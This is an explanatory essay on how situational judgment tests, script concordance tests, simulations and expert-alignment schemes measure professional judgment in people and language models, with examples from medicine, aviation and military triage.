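McDaniel and colleagues pooled studies of SJTs and job performance and estimated a correlation of 0.34 in 2001, then 0.26 in 2007, both after statistical corrections. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that the scores account for, so the estimate fell from about 12% to about 7%. Lievens and Motowidlo add that most of this research was concurrent, meaning that researchers tested people who already had the job and compared their scores with their current performance. This is weaker than evidence of predictive validity, because someone who learned the right answers at work will do well on both measures, even if the test could not have identified them beforehand.

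The 2007 meta-analysis also found that SJT scores explained only 1–2% more of the variation in performance than cognitive ability and personality already did. This is close to what Hedlund and colleagues report for army leaders and far below the 32% in the executives' simulation. A single study with an unusually large effect shouldn't outweigh a meta-analysis, so it seems doubtful that these tests measure a major, separate ability.

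There is better support for a smaller claim, that an SJT can pick up something relevant to clinical work that exams miss, though not much of it. Harrison Kell and colleagues wrote an SJT about helpful behaviour in medicine and gave it to students. Scores correlated 0.22 with the students' clinical performance in primary care and 0.20 with their skill in a role-play, but only 0.03 with their grades.

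A correlation of this size can be useful to an employer with thousands of applicants, because slightly better odds on each hire add up. It is much less useful for judging a single candidate, which is what someone does when deciding whether to rely on a particular AI system.

### Deleting the situation

A test might predict performance without measuring situational judgment. Krumm, Lievens and colleagues tested this possibility in *How “Situational” Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?* (2015) by giving some people a normal SJT and others only the lists of responses. If the right answer depends on the situation, people who cannot see it should do badly.

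The first experiment used a commercial teamwork test with 35 items, each with four responses. The 436 participants were students and working people. Those who saw the situations got an average of 20.6 items right, and those who did not got 17.7. Random guessing would give about nine. So participants who did not see the situations still beat guessing by about three-quarters as much as those who did.

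The description made no significant difference for between 46% and 71% of the test items. When researchers compare 35 items, a few will differ by chance, so they often require stronger evidence for each one. Krumm and colleagues report results with and without this stricter standard, which gives the range. The stricter standard makes it easier to conclude that the description did not matter, so the lower figure, still nearly half the test, is safer to quote.

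Teamwork items may be especially easy to answer without the situation descriptions, because much of the advice about teamwork applies everywhere. In their second experiment, Krumm and colleagues gave 552 pilots, who had been flying for an average of 16 years, ten items each on flying, teamwork and integrity. The pilots averaged 19.7 out of 30 with the descriptions and 16.5 without them. The descriptions made no significant difference for 43% of items on a looser standard and 63% on a stricter one. For the flying items alone, the counts were three and six out of ten. Lievens and Motowidlo later gave the 43% figure for the flying items, but it covers all three subjects. Krumm and colleagues also gave the flying items to 190 people who had never flown a plane, and they scored 5.3 out of 10, against 6.1 for the pilots.

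A published item from the flying test shows how people might pick the right response without reading the description of the situation. A pilot is carrying a nurse and a sick child at night when the alternator fails, leaving 15 to 30 minutes of battery power. The pilot can continue as planned or divert to one of three airfields. All four responses begin with declaring an emergency, and three include turning off electrical systems. They also include the distances to the airfields, one of which is in sight seven nautical miles away, while the other two are 32 and 40 miles away. A reader who sees only the responses can work out that the aircraft is short of electrical power and that one airfield is much closer than the others. The night-ward item has the same fault, because examining the patient now looks better than leaving him for an hour even without the description.

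Some items did depend on the situation. In the teamwork test, the ten items that clearly depended on it had responses tied to particular circumstances, such as how to involve the team when training material was needed urgently. Among the pilots, the description mattered most for items about flying whose responses were also tied to particular circumstances. On one flying item, the two groups differed by well over one standard deviation. Designers could use deletion to find such items and discard the rest.

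They would also need longer or better tests. Krumm and colleagues estimated reliability by splitting each test in half and comparing people's scores on the two parts. Reliability was below 0.30 for the ten-item versions that the pilots took and around 0.50 for the full teamwork test, which is normal for SJTs, whose items tend to measure a mixture of things. Low reliability matters little when researchers compare averages across hundreds of people, but it makes an individual's score hard to trust.

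The result has held up in a different kind of SJT. Schaepers, Freudenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of situation descriptions on the construct-related validity*, used a test in which each situation was written to bring out a particular personality trait. They gave 158 people one version with the situations and a matching version without them. The descriptions made no significant difference for 86–96% of items. The average correlation between scores and people's ratings of their own personality was nearly the same for the two versions (0.45 and 0.46). This is less striking than the pilots' result, because personality is supposed to persist across situations and a personality test has no right answers.

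### General knowledge, or a reading of the situation?

Lievens and Motowidlo conclude that SJTs mostly measure general knowledge about which behaviour works. A person who believes that considerate people get better results will favour the considerate response in almost any item, and will usually be right. People learn this from parents and schools before they apply for a job. In Krumm and colleagues' final experiment, 40 people thought aloud while answering the teamwork items without the situations. They compared the responses with one another and appealed to general principles, such as "Every opinion should be valued". Those who relied on such principles did better.

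Lievens and Motowidlo do not regard this as a defect. They cite research in which the general part of SJT scores predicted job performance about as well as the job-specific part. They recommend that designers measure general knowledge deliberately, and are willing to drop the situations from the test. This may be sensible for an employer hiring school-leavers, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether a doctor can tell when a patient is an exception to the general rule.

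Several researchers, including Melchers and Kleinmann (2016) in *Why Situational Judgment Is a Missing Component in the Theory of SJTs*, replied that a theory of these tests should still include situational judgment. One of their arguments was that the responses contain clues that readers can use to reconstruct a situation, which they then judge. The alternator item fits this account well.

In three studies with 1,239 people, reported in *Is it all in the eye of the beholder?*, Freudenstein, Schäpers and colleagues (2020) measured how each person perceived the situation in each test item, for example as more or less stressful. For most items, these perceptions predicted which response people chose, even when they had seen only the response options, without the situation description. This also held for items that become harder without the description, contrary to the researchers' expectation.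 Perceptions also predicted work-related outcomes beyond what test scores predicted.

These findings show that people picture the situation and use that picture when they answer, but they don't show that an accurate picture leads to a better score. A person who has seen only the responses may imagine a stressful emergency or a routine delay, and without a description, neither is wrong. People can also use general knowledge and an imagined situation together, so the two sides may be describing different parts of the same process.

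Test designers can find out how a candidate reads a situation by asking. In 2015, Thomas Rockstuhl and colleagues did this with a video test of encounters between people from different cultures. They asked candidates for the best response and also what the people in the scene were thinking and feeling. The answers to the second question improved predictions of performance in an international setting. Lievens and Motowidlo accept the result and point out that ordinary SJTs never include such a question.

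The licensing exam for American nurses, the NCLEX, does ask. Since April 2023 it has included case studies based on a clinical-judgment model from the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, which runs the exam. The model has six steps:

1. recognize cues
2. analyze cues
3. prioritize hypotheses
4. generate solutions
5. take action
6. evaluate outcomes

Each case study has one question for each step. A candidate might first read a patient's notes and highlight the findings that need follow-up, then later choose what to do. Noticing is scored separately from acting, so a candidate who overlooks a falling blood pressure loses marks even if they happen to choose the right action later. However, exam writers still decide what goes into the notes, and candidates know that something in them must matter. In the "take action" step, candidates only select an action on a screen.

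### Chatbots take the test

*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) tested five chatbots on an SJT about difficult social situations. The test has 12 situations with four responses each, and candidates pick the best and worst response to each situation. They gain a point for each correct choice and lose one for picking the opposite extreme, so scores run from −24 to 24 and guessing averages zero. When the test was developed, 109 experts rated the responses. The researchers chose this test because its answer key was not public, so no chatbot could have found it online.

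The comparison group was 276 people applying to train as pilots, a well-educated group that tends to do well on SJTs. They averaged 14.2. Each chatbot took the test ten times and also rated every response for effectiveness.

| Chatbot | Average score | Consistency between runs (1 = identical) | Correlation with experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Copilot | 17.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
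| You.com assistant | 16.8 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| ChatGPT | 14.5 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Gemini | 13.9 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Claude, Copilot and the You.com assistant scored significantly higher than the applicants, and the other two chatbots were level with them. When the chatbots missed the expert's choice, they usually picked the next best option, as the applicants did. AI companies have since replaced all five with much stronger models, so the ranking is out of date. The result still matters because it shows that chatbots could already match or beat a strong human group on a professional SJT two years ago, so a high score from a current model should not be surprising.

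The chatbots had some odd failures that the averages don't show. In one of the 12 situations, none of the chatbots picked the best response in any of its ten runs, although 59% of the applicants did. A shared error like this would be serious if many organisations relied on similar models, because they would all get the same kind of case wrong. Gemini and the You.com assistant also sometimes chose the same response as the best in one run and the worst in another.

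SJTs can also be used without right or wrong answers. *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests whether telling a model to act as a particular kind of person produces consistent behaviour. Experts in psychology wrote 20 scenarios that police officers might face, and a language model generated many variants of them. Each scenario has six reasonable responses, one for each trait in HEXACO, a standard model of personality whose traits include honesty-humility and conscientiousness. The researchers had models answer as invented police officers, each with a life story and a style, such as "tough cop" or "problem solver". They analysed 4 million responses, mainly from a small open model, Gemma 3 4B.

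Yost and colleagues found that the invented officers behaved consistently across repeated runs. Their trait scores also predicted results on separate tests of truthfulness and emotional understanding. The researchers interpret the traits as stable tendencies in the model's behaviour, not as a human personality. An organisation might well want to know whether its system leans towards caution or pleasing people.

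But this kind of consistency is different from judgment. A good officer might be gentle with a lost child and firm with an armed man. A system that always chose the most agreeable response would get a very stable profile on this test but handle some of the cases badly. The test can't show which ones, because all six responses are meant to be reasonable.

### What a high score leaves open

Keeping the answer key secret stops a model from looking up the answers, but it does not make the items unfamiliar. SJTs are built from common workplace conflicts, and the web is full of advice about those, along with practice tests for job applicants. If Lievens and Motowidlo are right, SJTs mostly reward general knowledge about sensible behaviour. This knowledge is very thoroughly documented, so we should expect a language model to have it. Human candidates have usually learned it by dealing with people,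 and may have learned other useful things along the way that a model might not learn from reading.

The correlation of 0.26 comes from studies of people, which affects what an employer can infer from an AI system's score. In people, answering well and working well may share causes such as conscientiousness or experience. Those causes may be absent or connected differently in a model. Mittelstädt and colleagues accept that the human validity figures may not carry over to chatbots. To find out, someone would have to test a range of AI systems, put them to work on the same kind of task and compare the two sets of results.

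Choosing an action from a list is also easier than taking it. In the night-ward item, a model only has to choose response B. On a real ward, a system handling the doctor's messages would receive the nurse's call among dozens of others. It would have to realise that this call mattered and interrupt a task it had already begun, without a list of responses to prompt it. People also fail to do what they know they should, which is why some SJTs ask what they would do rather than what they should do. A model's answer about what it would do is a prediction of its own behaviour, and evaluators should check it against what the model does when it can act.

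Mittelstädt and colleagues report a few cases, even within the test, in which a chatbot recommended the action that it had rated, on average, the least appropriate of the four. They suggest that users would have to ask the same question several times to get reliable advice. Someone wondering how to approach a difficult colleague could do that, but asking repeatedly would not detect an error that the model makes every time.

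### Running the deletion experiment on a model

Evaluators could learn more from an SJT by repeating Krumm and colleagues' experiment on the model they are testing. Mittelstädt and colleagues gave the chatbots complete items, so we can't tell how much of Claude's score of 19.4 depended on the situations. If Claude would have scored 16 from the responses alone, the situations added only about three points.

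The experiment is easier with a model than with people. A person cannot forget a description after reading it, so Krumm and colleagues needed two separate groups. A model can take both versions of every item in separate conversations, provided it keeps no memory between them. The evaluator should run each version many times, shuffle the order of the responses, and report both scores and the difference between them. The difference for each item is more informative than the total difference, which could obscure a few items that depend on the situation among many that do not.

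A small difference could mean that the model is applying general rules or reconstructing the situation from the responses, as people seem to do. The model may also have seen the item in training and could remember the missing description. Using unpublished items would rule out memory. Giving experienced professionals the responses alone would help assess the other two explanations. If they also find the right answer without the situation, the item is at fault, and its author should rewrite the responses to reveal less.

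A large difference would show that the model uses the description, but not that it could have picked out the same facts itself, since the item's author chose them. It also would not show that the model responds to the right detail in the description. To test this, evaluators can change one fact, such as whether the patient being admitted is stable, and see whether the answer changes when it should.

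## How can judgment be scored when experts disagree?

An evaluator who changes one fact in a case to see whether a model's answer changes needs a standard for how much the answer should change. Experienced professionals often disagree about that. Writers of ordinary exams treat questions that divide experts as bad questions and drop them, but dropping every such question from a test of judgment would leave mostly easy cases.

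Test designers have tried two ways of scoring judgment when experts disagree. Medical schools use script concordance tests (SCTs), which keep the full range of a panel's answers and give partial credit for minority views. A US military research programme called In the Moment instead measures how closely an AI system's decisions match those of one particular person.

### How a script concordance test works

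The script concordance test (SCT) takes its name from a theory about how clinicians organise what they know. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes a script as a network of links between illnesses, their signs and the possible treatments. An ear, nose and throat specialist who has been thinking about one patient's vertigo switches scripts when the next patient arrives with a lump in the neck, and thinks of different questions and examinations. Clinicians refine their scripts with every patient. According to the theory, they reason by constantly judging how each new finding affects an idea they already have, and an SCT samples those judgments one at a time.

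Here is a made-up question about a patient like the one on the night ward.

> A man had part of his bowel removed two days ago. He has some abdominal pain and no fever. If you were thinking of a leak where the surgeon rejoined the bowel, and then you found that his pulse had risen from 80 to 105, would this diagnosis become much less likely (−2), less likely (−1), neither more nor less likely (0), more likely (+1) or much more likely (+2)?

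Other questions use the same scale for the usefulness of a scan or the risk of a treatment. Candidates must judge each new finding separately, ignoring the raised pulse when they answer the next question. Fournier and colleagues advise against asking about the same diagnosis twice in a row, because candidates tend to add the findings together.

The format covers only part of situational judgment. The question supplies both the diagnosis and the finding, so candidates do not have to think of a leak or decide to check the pulse. They also cannot hand the case to someone else. Fournier and colleagues stress that 0 means the finding makes no difference, and that candidates should not choose it when they have no opinion.

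### Credit for minority answers

The panel members take the test alone, under the same conditions as the candidates. The credit for an answer is then

credit = panellists who chose that answer ÷ panellists who chose the most popular answer.

Suppose 15 surgeons answer the question about the pulse.

| Answer | Panellists | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| More likely (+1) | 8 | 8 ÷ 8 = 1 |
| No change (0) | 4 | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 |
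| Much more likely (+2) | 3 | 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375 |
| Less likely or much less likely | 0 | 0 |

The surgeons' average answer, 0.93, would hide their disagreement, but this scoring method still gives some credit for minority answers. The candidate's score is their average credit per question, multiplied by 100.

Under this formula, even experts normally score in the 70s rather than close to 100. If the 15 surgeons took the test themselves, they would average 0.74 on this question, because seven of them did not choose the most popular answer.

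The formula also gives no credit for recognizing that a question is contested. A model asked the question 15 times would average 0.74 if its answers split 8, 4 and 3 like the panel's, but would get full marks if it gave the panel's most popular answer every time. A system that is supposed to escalate hard cases needs to identify which ones would divide the experts. Evaluators could check for this by comparing the spread of a model's repeated answers with the spread of the panel's, although a model that always gives the same answer may still be able to report that it is unsure.

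### How well the tests work for people

For high-stakes exams, Fournier and colleagues recommend at least 15 panellists. Panels of fewer than ten give less dependable results, and going above 20 adds little. The researchers prefer doctors with broad experience in the field to narrow specialists, because the panel should represent the profession the candidate wants to join. A test with 20 cases and 60 questions takes about an hour and usually has a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) above 0.75, well above the norm for situational judgment tests. Alpha measures how consistently the questions rank the same people. It does not measure whether another panel of 15 would have produced the same scores.

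Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues gave 90 questions to 155 people and kept the best 70 (*The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, 2009). On those 70 questions, medical students averaged 51.6, residents (qualified doctors training in the specialty) 71.2 and practising radiation oncologists 76.7. Reliability (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.90, though choosing questions after seeing people's answers tends to inflate that figure.

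These results support the test's construct validity, since a test of clinical judgment should rank specialists above students, but a plain knowledge test would probably give the same ranking. The best evidence that the test measures judgment would be a large gap between residents and specialists, because residents already have most of the textbook knowledge and mainly lack experience. That gap was only 5.5 points, compared with nearly 20 between students and residents. Fournier and colleagues wrote in 2008 that researchers still needed to study how SCT scores relate to knowledge exam scores and to clinicians' performance.

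### Language models take the test

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues turned the format into a benchmark for AI. They collected 750 questions from ten datasets in several countries. Nine of the datasets had never been released, so their questions were less likely to have been in the models' training data. For comparison, they had answers from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors).

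The preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* covered four models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the version published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, which covered ten. The table combines the scores from the preprint's abstract and that summary, with a dash where a model appears in only one.

| Model | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 67.8 |
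| GPT-4o | 63.6 | 63.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.8 | – |
| o1-preview | 58.5 | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | – | 55.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.4 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | – | 52.1 |

The models did much worse on these tests than they usually do on multiple-choice medical exams. They matched or beat the students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. Since experts lose marks too, o3's score of 67.8 is closer to expert level than it looks.

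The published study traced part of the shortfall to overconfidence. The models chose the ends of the scale too often. The study also found them repeatedly "failing to recognize when new information should not alter clinical hypotheses". ICT&health's *Study* (2025), a trade-press report, adds that experienced clinicians quickly dismissed irrelevant facts, while the models tried to explain why those facts mattered.

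Models trained to reason step by step were especially likely to give strong answers, and three of them scored below GPT-4o, which has no such training. PcMED Project suggests that the training may make models less flexible when a case is uncertain. That can't be the whole explanation, because o3 is also a reasoning model and came first. Later evidence against it comes from *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), which included the same 750 questions as one of 30 medical benchmarks. Increasing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss models improved results on almost every benchmark, and the SCT questions were not one of the two exceptions named in the paper. More reasoning does not seem to harm performance on these questions, though this comparison did not test the effect of more training in reasoning.

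Companies have since replaced every model in the table, so the gap between models and attending physicians may have closed. Medmarks covers 61 models, including GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best overall results on its benchmarks with fixed answers. But that ranking combines 19 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, so it isn't evidence that Gemini 3 Pro interprets uncertain findings as well as a senior doctor. The questions have also been public since McCoy's study, so newer models could have been trained on them.

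### Cautious answers score better

Critics of SCTs object that candidates can raise their scores by avoiding the ends of the scale, without knowing any more medicine. Fournier and colleagues describe a related problem. They warn that test-wise students will notice if the best answer is usually −1 or +1, and advise test writers to spread the best answers evenly over the scale.

Spreading them does not solve the problem. In the invented test below, 15 panellists answer five questions, and the most popular answer is different for each question. Question 4 is the one about the pulse.

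| Question | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

Two candidates, Carla and Dev, know the same medicine. Both can tell which way the evidence points in questions 1, 2, 4 and 5, and wrongly think the irrelevant finding in question 3 supports the diagnosis. Carla always answers strongly, with −2 or +2, while Dev always answers −1 or +1. Carla scores 55 and Dev scores 69. Someone who answers 0 to every question without reading them scores 44.

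If Dev also realised that the finding in question 3 was irrelevant, he would score 82. That is higher than the 76 the average panellist would get, even though Dev never recognises strong evidence as strong.

McCoy's models answered like Carla, so how they use the scale may explain some of their shortfall, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Carla would have gained 20 points by recognising the irrelevant finding, and missing it is a failure of judgment. Overreacting can also harm patients, because a doctor who treats a weak sign as near-proof may stop looking for other causes.

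The wording of the scale makes it hard to say how much of this is overreaction. In the labels that Fournier and colleagues suggest for diagnostic questions, −2 ("very unlikely") describes how probable the diagnosis is now, while +1 ("more likely") describes a change. A doctor who thought a leak was very unlikely and now thinks it merely unlikely could defend −1, because a leak is still unlikely, or +1, because it is more likely than before.

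An evaluator can learn more from the same answers by reporting three figures instead of one: how often the model gets the direction right, how often it recognises an irrelevant finding, and how strongly it reacts compared with the panel. Carla and Dev would get identical results on the first two.

### When disagreement is just error

The formula treats a minority view as partly right. Sometimes it is simply wrong, because a finding has a real effect on the probability of a diagnosis, whatever the panel thinks. The size of the effect depends on how much more common the finding is in patients who have the condition than in patients who don't. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and

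odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose 5% of men in this patient's position have a leak, and a rise in pulse like his is three times as common in those with a leak as in those without. The odds go from 5:95 to 15:95, so the probability rises from 5% to about 14%, and "more likely" is correct. The four surgeons who answered "no change" are mistaken, however experienced they are, but a candidate who makes the same mistake still gets half a point. The three who answered "much more likely" may not disagree with the majority, since people can agree that a risk has nearly tripled and use different words for it.

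The formula works worst when a panel is badly split. If seven panellists answer −2, seven answer +2 and one answers 0, candidates get full marks for either of two opposite views. Fournier and colleagues accept that questions with very wide disagreement reflect measurement error and are not useful. They still want some disagreement, citing evidence that questions that divide the panel better distinguish experienced candidates from inexperienced ones. They leave open how much consensus a question needs.

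Partial credit is easier to defend when the question is what to do. Fournier and colleagues give the example of an elderly patient with a history of slightly poor kidney function who may have a blood clot in the lung. A CT scan could confirm or rule out the clot, but the dye it requires could damage the kidneys. Two doctors might agree on the size of both risks and still weigh them differently, and nothing in the hospital's records would show that one of them was wrong.

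Disagreement within a panel has at least three sources: mistakes, different uses of words and different priorities. Vote counts cannot separate these, but the panellists' reasons might. Medical teachers already collect reasons for learning by concordance, a version of the format in which students see the experts' answers and explanations after giving their own. *Learning-by-Concordance Approach in Health Professions Education* (Roche, Rodriguez Turcot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies of it, and in most of them the experts had written a justification for each answer. A test designer with these justifications could remove votes based on a misreading of the case before calculating the credits. But someone would have to decide what counts as a misreading, and might remove views that are merely unpopular.

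Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016) point out in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* that the rival ways to score an SCT reflect different ideas of what the test measures.

### Asking two doctors and a referee

The newer benchmark *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of question but gives no partial credit. Its 194 cases are built from the notes of real patients in the emergency department of a large academic hospital. The model receives information in the order the doctors did, and at each step it must assess how a new test result or examination finding affects each of three to five possible diagnoses. Two emergency physicians rated every step independently, and a third settled their disagreements to produce a single answer key.

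Mehandru and colleagues break two of Fournier and colleagues' rules. The first is not to let a case develop over several questions, because the answers then depend on one another and an early mistake can lose marks repeatedly. There is a good reason to break this rule, since a real doctor also has to live with early mistakes, and part of the skill is recovering from them. Fournier and colleagues also recommend using far more than three doctors. Mehandru and colleagues say they used only three because the work needed specialists and took a lot of their time. The small panel is a more serious weakness, because one referee's opinion decides every disputed question.

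The two physicians gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time. They agreed much more on the order of the diagnoses at the end of the case, with a correlation of 0.77. Some of the disagreement on the five-point scale may be about wording, since doctors who differ over how strongly a finding counts can still reach the same conclusion.

Mehandru and colleagues sensibly use the doctors' agreement with each other as the target for models, instead of 100%. But a model that meets this target is not necessarily as good as the doctors, because its answers are compared with a key that a third doctor has checked. That key should contain fewer slips than any one doctor's ratings, so it is easier for a good candidate to agree with. For a fair comparison, the evaluator would score the model against each doctor separately. The same issue comes up when experts grade open-ended work.

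For each step, they calculate a statistic called weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (actual disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

A difference of one point on the scale counts as 0.25 and a difference of four points as 1, so rating strong evidence for a diagnosis as strong evidence against it is penalized four times as heavily as being slightly too cautious. The chance level depends on how often the model and the doctors use each answer. A model that always answers 0 therefore gets a kappa of zero, whereas it scored 44 out of 100 under the partial-credit formula on the invented test.

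Kappa also changes the result for Carla and Dev, even though their answers haven't changed. With the panel's most popular answers as the key, Carla gets 0.60 and Dev gets 0.57, so she is now slightly ahead. If two models differ mainly in how extreme their ratings are, the choice of formula can determine which one appears to have better judgment. Publishing the models' individual answers alongside the panel's would let other researchers check whether a ranking holds under a different formula.

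### Matching one person's decisions

A panel's range of views is little help to a medic who has to choose which of two casualties to treat first. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set up the In the Moment programme for difficult decisions like this, which may have several right answers. The programme aims to describe how a trusted human decides and then set an AI system to decide the same way.

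The description uses four attributes that appear in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a slide presentation by the programme's evaluation team (McVay, de Visser and colleagues).

| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far the person ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | How far the person favours patients closer to their own military unit |
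| Personal safety | How far the person puts their own safety first when there is danger |
| Search or stay | How far the person looks for more casualties instead of treating the ones already found |

People answer triage problems that show where they stand on each attribute. The alignment score then measures how closely an AI system's decisions match a person's on those problems. For example, a medic might face ten choices between a patient from her own unit and a slightly worse-injured stranger, and pick the patient from her unit seven times. A system that does so six times is better aligned with her on affiliation than one that does so twice. The second system would be the better match for a colleague who picked his own unit's patient only once.

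Systems set to match a target came significantly closer to it than an unadjusted baseline system on all four attributes and on combinations of attributes, including profiles taken from real participants. The improvement held across different language models, such as Mistral and DeepSeek. It was also larger than the variation between people, which matters because a system that could be adjusted only slightly would suit everyone about equally well.

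The biggest difference between an alignment score and an SCT is that an alignment score does not measure whether the decision was right. An SCT gives no credit for an answer that no panellist chose, whereas In the Moment would give a high score to any decision that matched the person's, including a bad one. The problem is clearest with affiliation focus. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated, so a medic who treats a less urgent case first because he belongs to her unit is breaking the rule, and a system well aligned with her would break it too. If two soldiers need help equally urgently, the convention does not determine whom to treat first, and copying a trusted person is more reasonable.

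An evaluator could combine the two approaches by having a panel rule out the unacceptable options, then letting the individual's preferences decide among the rest. The evaluator would check separately whether the system stays within the panel's limits and whether its choices within them match the individual's preferences.

### What the military medics thought

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 medical personnel, 52 of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and report results for 64. After each participant completed the assessment, the researchers chose the available AI profiles most and least similar to the participant's. They then showed the participant the decisions of an aligned, a misaligned and a baseline system, and the participant rated their trust in each system.

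The more closely a system's decisions matched a medic's own, the more the medic tended to trust it. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems varied on one attribute and 0.23 when they varied on several. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

Participants also chose which system they would rather delegate to. The participants McVay and colleagues call "delegators" preferred the aligned system to the baseline in 85% of these forced choices. The presentation doesn't define "delegators", so the figure may leave out people who were reluctant to delegate at all.

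The 85% is compatible with the correlation of 0.22, though it sounds far more impressive. A forced choice shows which system someone prefers but not by how much, so a slight preference that most people share can produce a lopsided vote. It also leaves out the option of keeping the decision for oneself, so the result doesn't show that participants would hand over a casualty to either system.

The evaluation team also used virtual reality to check whether the assessment describes people accurately. Medics carried out triage in an open simulated scene, where they could move around and choose what to do. Their earlier answers predicted aspects of their behaviour, including the order in which they treated patients, whom they evacuated, how they tagged casualties by priority and how they reacted to a threat. Few situational judgment tests have this kind of support. However, McVay and colleagues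 do not report effect sizes, so the predictions could be anything from useful to barely better than chance. The simulation also tested only people, so it is no evidence that an AI system matched to their answers would behave as they did in an open scene.

### Trust is different from trustworthiness

The In the Moment results are about trust, which is a person's willingness to rely on something. Trustworthiness is whether relying on it would turn out well. An evaluator has to measure the two separately because people trust systems that fail them and refuse to use systems that would have helped.

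Trust still matters. A medic who distrusts a sound system will ignore it, so it won't help the wounded. A medic who shares a system's priorities can also predict what it will do, and so notice more easily when something has gone wrong. There is also a moral argument for alignment, since a decision that depends on values should arguably reflect the values of the person who answers for the result.

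A professional's trust can also be evidence of quality. Combat medics know a lot about treating casualties, so if a system left a severe bleed untreated, most of them would probably notice and stop trusting it. Their approval would therefore be stronger evidence than a layperson's.

The value of medics' trust ratings as evidence depends on what their trust responds to. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting intuition, regular cues and good feedback, apply here too. A medic who had worked beside a system for a year and seen what happened to its patients would have a basis for an opinion. The participants in this study rated their trust immediately after seeing the decisions. The researchers varied how closely the system resembled the participant, so the study shows that people put slightly more trust in a system that decides as they do. This would be equally true of medics with poor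 judgment. If a medic tends to search for new casualties too early and leave the current one unstable, a system aligned with that medic will do the same, and the medic will see nothing wrong with it.

This is a particular problem if the medic is also supposed to supervise the system. Suppose the medic and the system each make a serious mistake in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in only 1% of cases, and the medic could catch the system's mistakes in the other 9%. If the system copies the medic so well that it makes the same mistakes, both are wrong in the same 10% of cases, and the medic catches none of them. Close alignment therefore makes delegation feel safer, even though it removes much of the protection that supervision provides.

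Willingness to delegate is weak evidence that delegation is safe, unless the people choosing have shown that they trust a system more when its decisions are better. Researchers could test this by asking medics to choose between a system that shares their priorities but sometimes makes clear medical errors, such as tagging a treatable patient as beyond help, and one that has different priorities but makes no such errors. If the medics chose the second system, their preferences would deserve some weight, but if they chose the first, a high rate of delegation would be a warning.

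## How do medicine and aviation test people's judgment in simulators?

In a simulator, candidates have to work out what is happening and act on it without a list of responses to choose from, often while the situation gets worse. Medical schools and airlines both assess judgment this way, but medicine mostly puts one candidate through many short cases, while aviation puts a crew through a single long one.

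### Actors and mannequins

Medical schools have used the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) since the 1970s. Candidates rotate through a circuit of timed stations. At each station they have a few minutes with a patient, usually a trained actor, and might have to take a history, examine an abdomen or break bad news. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* attributes the format's success to control over patients and examiners, and to clear definitions of the skills that examiners assess.

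An actor could play the man on the night ward who "isn't right" two days after bowel surgery, and wince when the candidate presses on his belly. Because the actor can't make his pulse race, the examiner tells the candidate the rate, but only if the candidate tries to take it, so the station also tests whether the candidate thinks to check the pulse.

Hospitals simulate emergencies with high-fidelity mannequins, which breathe, have a pulse and respond to drugs under computer control. An operator can keep lowering the mannequin's blood pressure until the candidate acts. The candidate may act correctly but too late, or phone the surgeon and get no answer. A single scenario like this can test whether the candidate notices the problem, acts on it and calls for help.

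### Checklists or experts' ratings?

Examiners score a station in two ways. They use a checklist of specific actions, such as asking about fever, that a panel of experts has agreed on in advance. They also give a global rating, which is their overall judgment of the performance, for example on a scale from novice to expert.

Checklists may penalize experts, even though they look more objective. A surgeon who recognizes a leak after three questions loses marks for the other seven on the list, while a student who asks all ten gets full marks and may never suspect a leak. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, observed that expert clinicians interview patients differently from novices and that OSCE scoring had not traditionally allowed for this. To identify the differences, they filmed 14 medical students, 14 residents and 14 family physicians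 interviewing actors.

Many medical educators came to believe that global ratings rise with expertise but checklist scores do not. Wood and Pugh, at the University of Ottawa, traced this belief mainly to a study with two psychiatry stations. They compared both kinds of score at 27 stations, using internal medicine residents in their first four years of training. Only one station showed the expected pattern. At 13 stations, the two scores rose equally with training.

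This is good evidence against the general rule, but fourth-year residents are still trainees. Experts who take shortcuts may have 20 years of practice, and nobody with that much experience took the test.

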